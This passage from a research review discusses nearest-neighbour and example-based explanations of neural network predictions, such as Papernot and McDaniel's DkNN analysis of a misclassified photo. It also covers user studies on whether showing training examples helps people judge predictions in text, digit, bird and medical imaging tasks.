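Calibrating conformity against held-out examples, as Papernot and McDaniel do, didn't improve the highlights either. For a fixed label, losing supporting neighbours can never raise the p-value, so calibration can create ties between words but can't reverse their order. So any advantage of conformity comes from how it changes when a word is deleted, not from better calibration.

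### Showing the neighbours themselves

Papernot and McDaniel's main example of using neighbours to explain a prediction is a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium. A ResNet trained on ImageNet labels it "basketball", and earlier researchers had presented this mistake as a sign of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel searched the last hidden layer for the ten nearest training images in the basketball class. Seven showed black players and three showed white ones. The basketballs were similar in colour to the football and also in the air.

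When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the football out of the photograph of Obama, the prediction changed to "racket". The nearest "racket" images all showed white tennis players against green backgrounds, whose white clothes and raised hands resembled Obama's. They conclude that the ball, as well as skin colour, contributed to the first prediction.

The crop is the stronger evidence for this because it changed the prediction, while the neighbours only suggest possible causes. All ten neighbours were basketball pictures because the search covered only that class. To tell whether seven black players out of ten is informative, we would need the share of black players in the whole class, which Papernot and McDaniel don't report. If that share is also about 70%, the neighbours provide no evidence that skin colour mattered.

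Neighbours have been less useful as explanations for text than for images. Wallace and colleagues found no neighbours that people could interpret for either SST or SNLI. Two pictures of players reaching for a ball obviously look alike, but two positive reviews may have nothing visible in common except their label.

Later studies of SNLI are more encouraging. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) uses neighbours in the representations of BERT, a larger pretrained language model, to find misleading associations and mislabelled training examples. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) uses a version of SNLI in which annotators explain their labels. It finds that the explanation for an example often also applies to the training example the method retrieves, but the closest example sometimes has a different label from the prediction. Both papers' findings come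 from researchers reading selected examples, so they don't show that the neighbours would help a user.

The neighbours explain DkNN's label directly because they determine it. For a softmax prediction, they are only similar cases, and the network might have given the same answer if it had been trained without them. Influence functions, which Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) review in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, address that possibility more directly by estimating how the loss on an input would change if a particular example had been left out of training.

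### Which neighbours to show people

A person is unlikely to read 375 neighbours to check one prediction, so a system has to select a few, and the closest ones may not be the most helpful. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) considers sets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 training examples.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 English speakers to judge a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. Each reading came with three training images from the predicted class. One group saw the nearest neighbours, and the other saw images chosen because they resembled a typical member of the class in the regions that most influenced the network's prediction.

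People who saw the nearest neighbours judged 65% of the readings correctly and took 15.7 seconds per item, compared with 70% and 12.9 seconds for those who saw typical images. A malformed digit often has malformed neighbours, which can make a mistake look reasonable, while a typical digit makes the mismatch easier to see. The study had no group without examples, so it doesn't show whether nearest neighbours are better than no examples.

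Showing only the predicted class can also mislead people. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, asked 60 people without specialist knowledge to accept or reject a network's identifications of birds, about half of which were wrong. Everyone saw five training images with each bird:

| Images shown | Correct predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions rejected (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
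| Five from the predicted class | 90.99 | 22.28 | 54.55 |
| One from each of the five likeliest classes | 79.78 | 49.31 | 64.58 |

People who saw several classes were more sceptical of predictions in general, but better at judging which were correct. They accepted correct predictions 29 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 13 points for the other group.

The improvement is less impressive at the network's normal accuracy of 88.59%. If people behaved as they did in the study, showing several classes would catch about three more errors per 100 predictions but reject about ten more correct ones. Accepting every prediction would give the highest overall accuracy. Showing several classes is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a needless rejection.

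DkNN searches all classes, so its neighbours can include the alternatives people need to see. But if the last layer's neighbours all have the same label, showing only those would leave out the alternatives, just as showing the five images from the predicted class does.

### Whether examples improve decisions

Choosing better examples doesn't guarantee that people will make better decisions than if they saw only the prediction. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested this by asking people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Showing people two similar training reviews, one genuine and one deceptive, didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

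Seeing the machine's prediction raised accuracy to 61.9%, and adding the similar reviews raised it to 69.7%. The machine itself was 87% accurate, so people could improve just by following it more often, whether or not they learned anything from the examples. In a reanalysis, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, estimate that the examples added 8 percentage points to accuracy. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model added 10 points, and highlighting random words added 7. Much of the benefit of the examples may therefore have come from making the machine more persuasive. (The machine was a linear model, so the examples were not neighbours in a neural network's representations.)

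Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already knows how inputs relate to the true answers. Such an explanation can still help real people by making information easier to use. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments on decisions made with AI, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

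Persuasive explanations are especially dangerous when the prediction is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that examples often make people rely more on AI predictions, including incorrect ones.

The evidence from medicine is somewhat more favourable. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They associate example-based methods with improvements in clinicians' opinions and performance. In one study, these explanations raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. This category is much broader than neighbour lookup, since it also includes prototypes that a network learns during training and images altered to change the prediction. About 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias,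 often because they involved few clinicians.

Only six of the studies explicitly measured whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that the explanations helped, two that they did harm, and one that they had no effect. The sixth, which used learned prototypes, found that explanations made clinicians more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.
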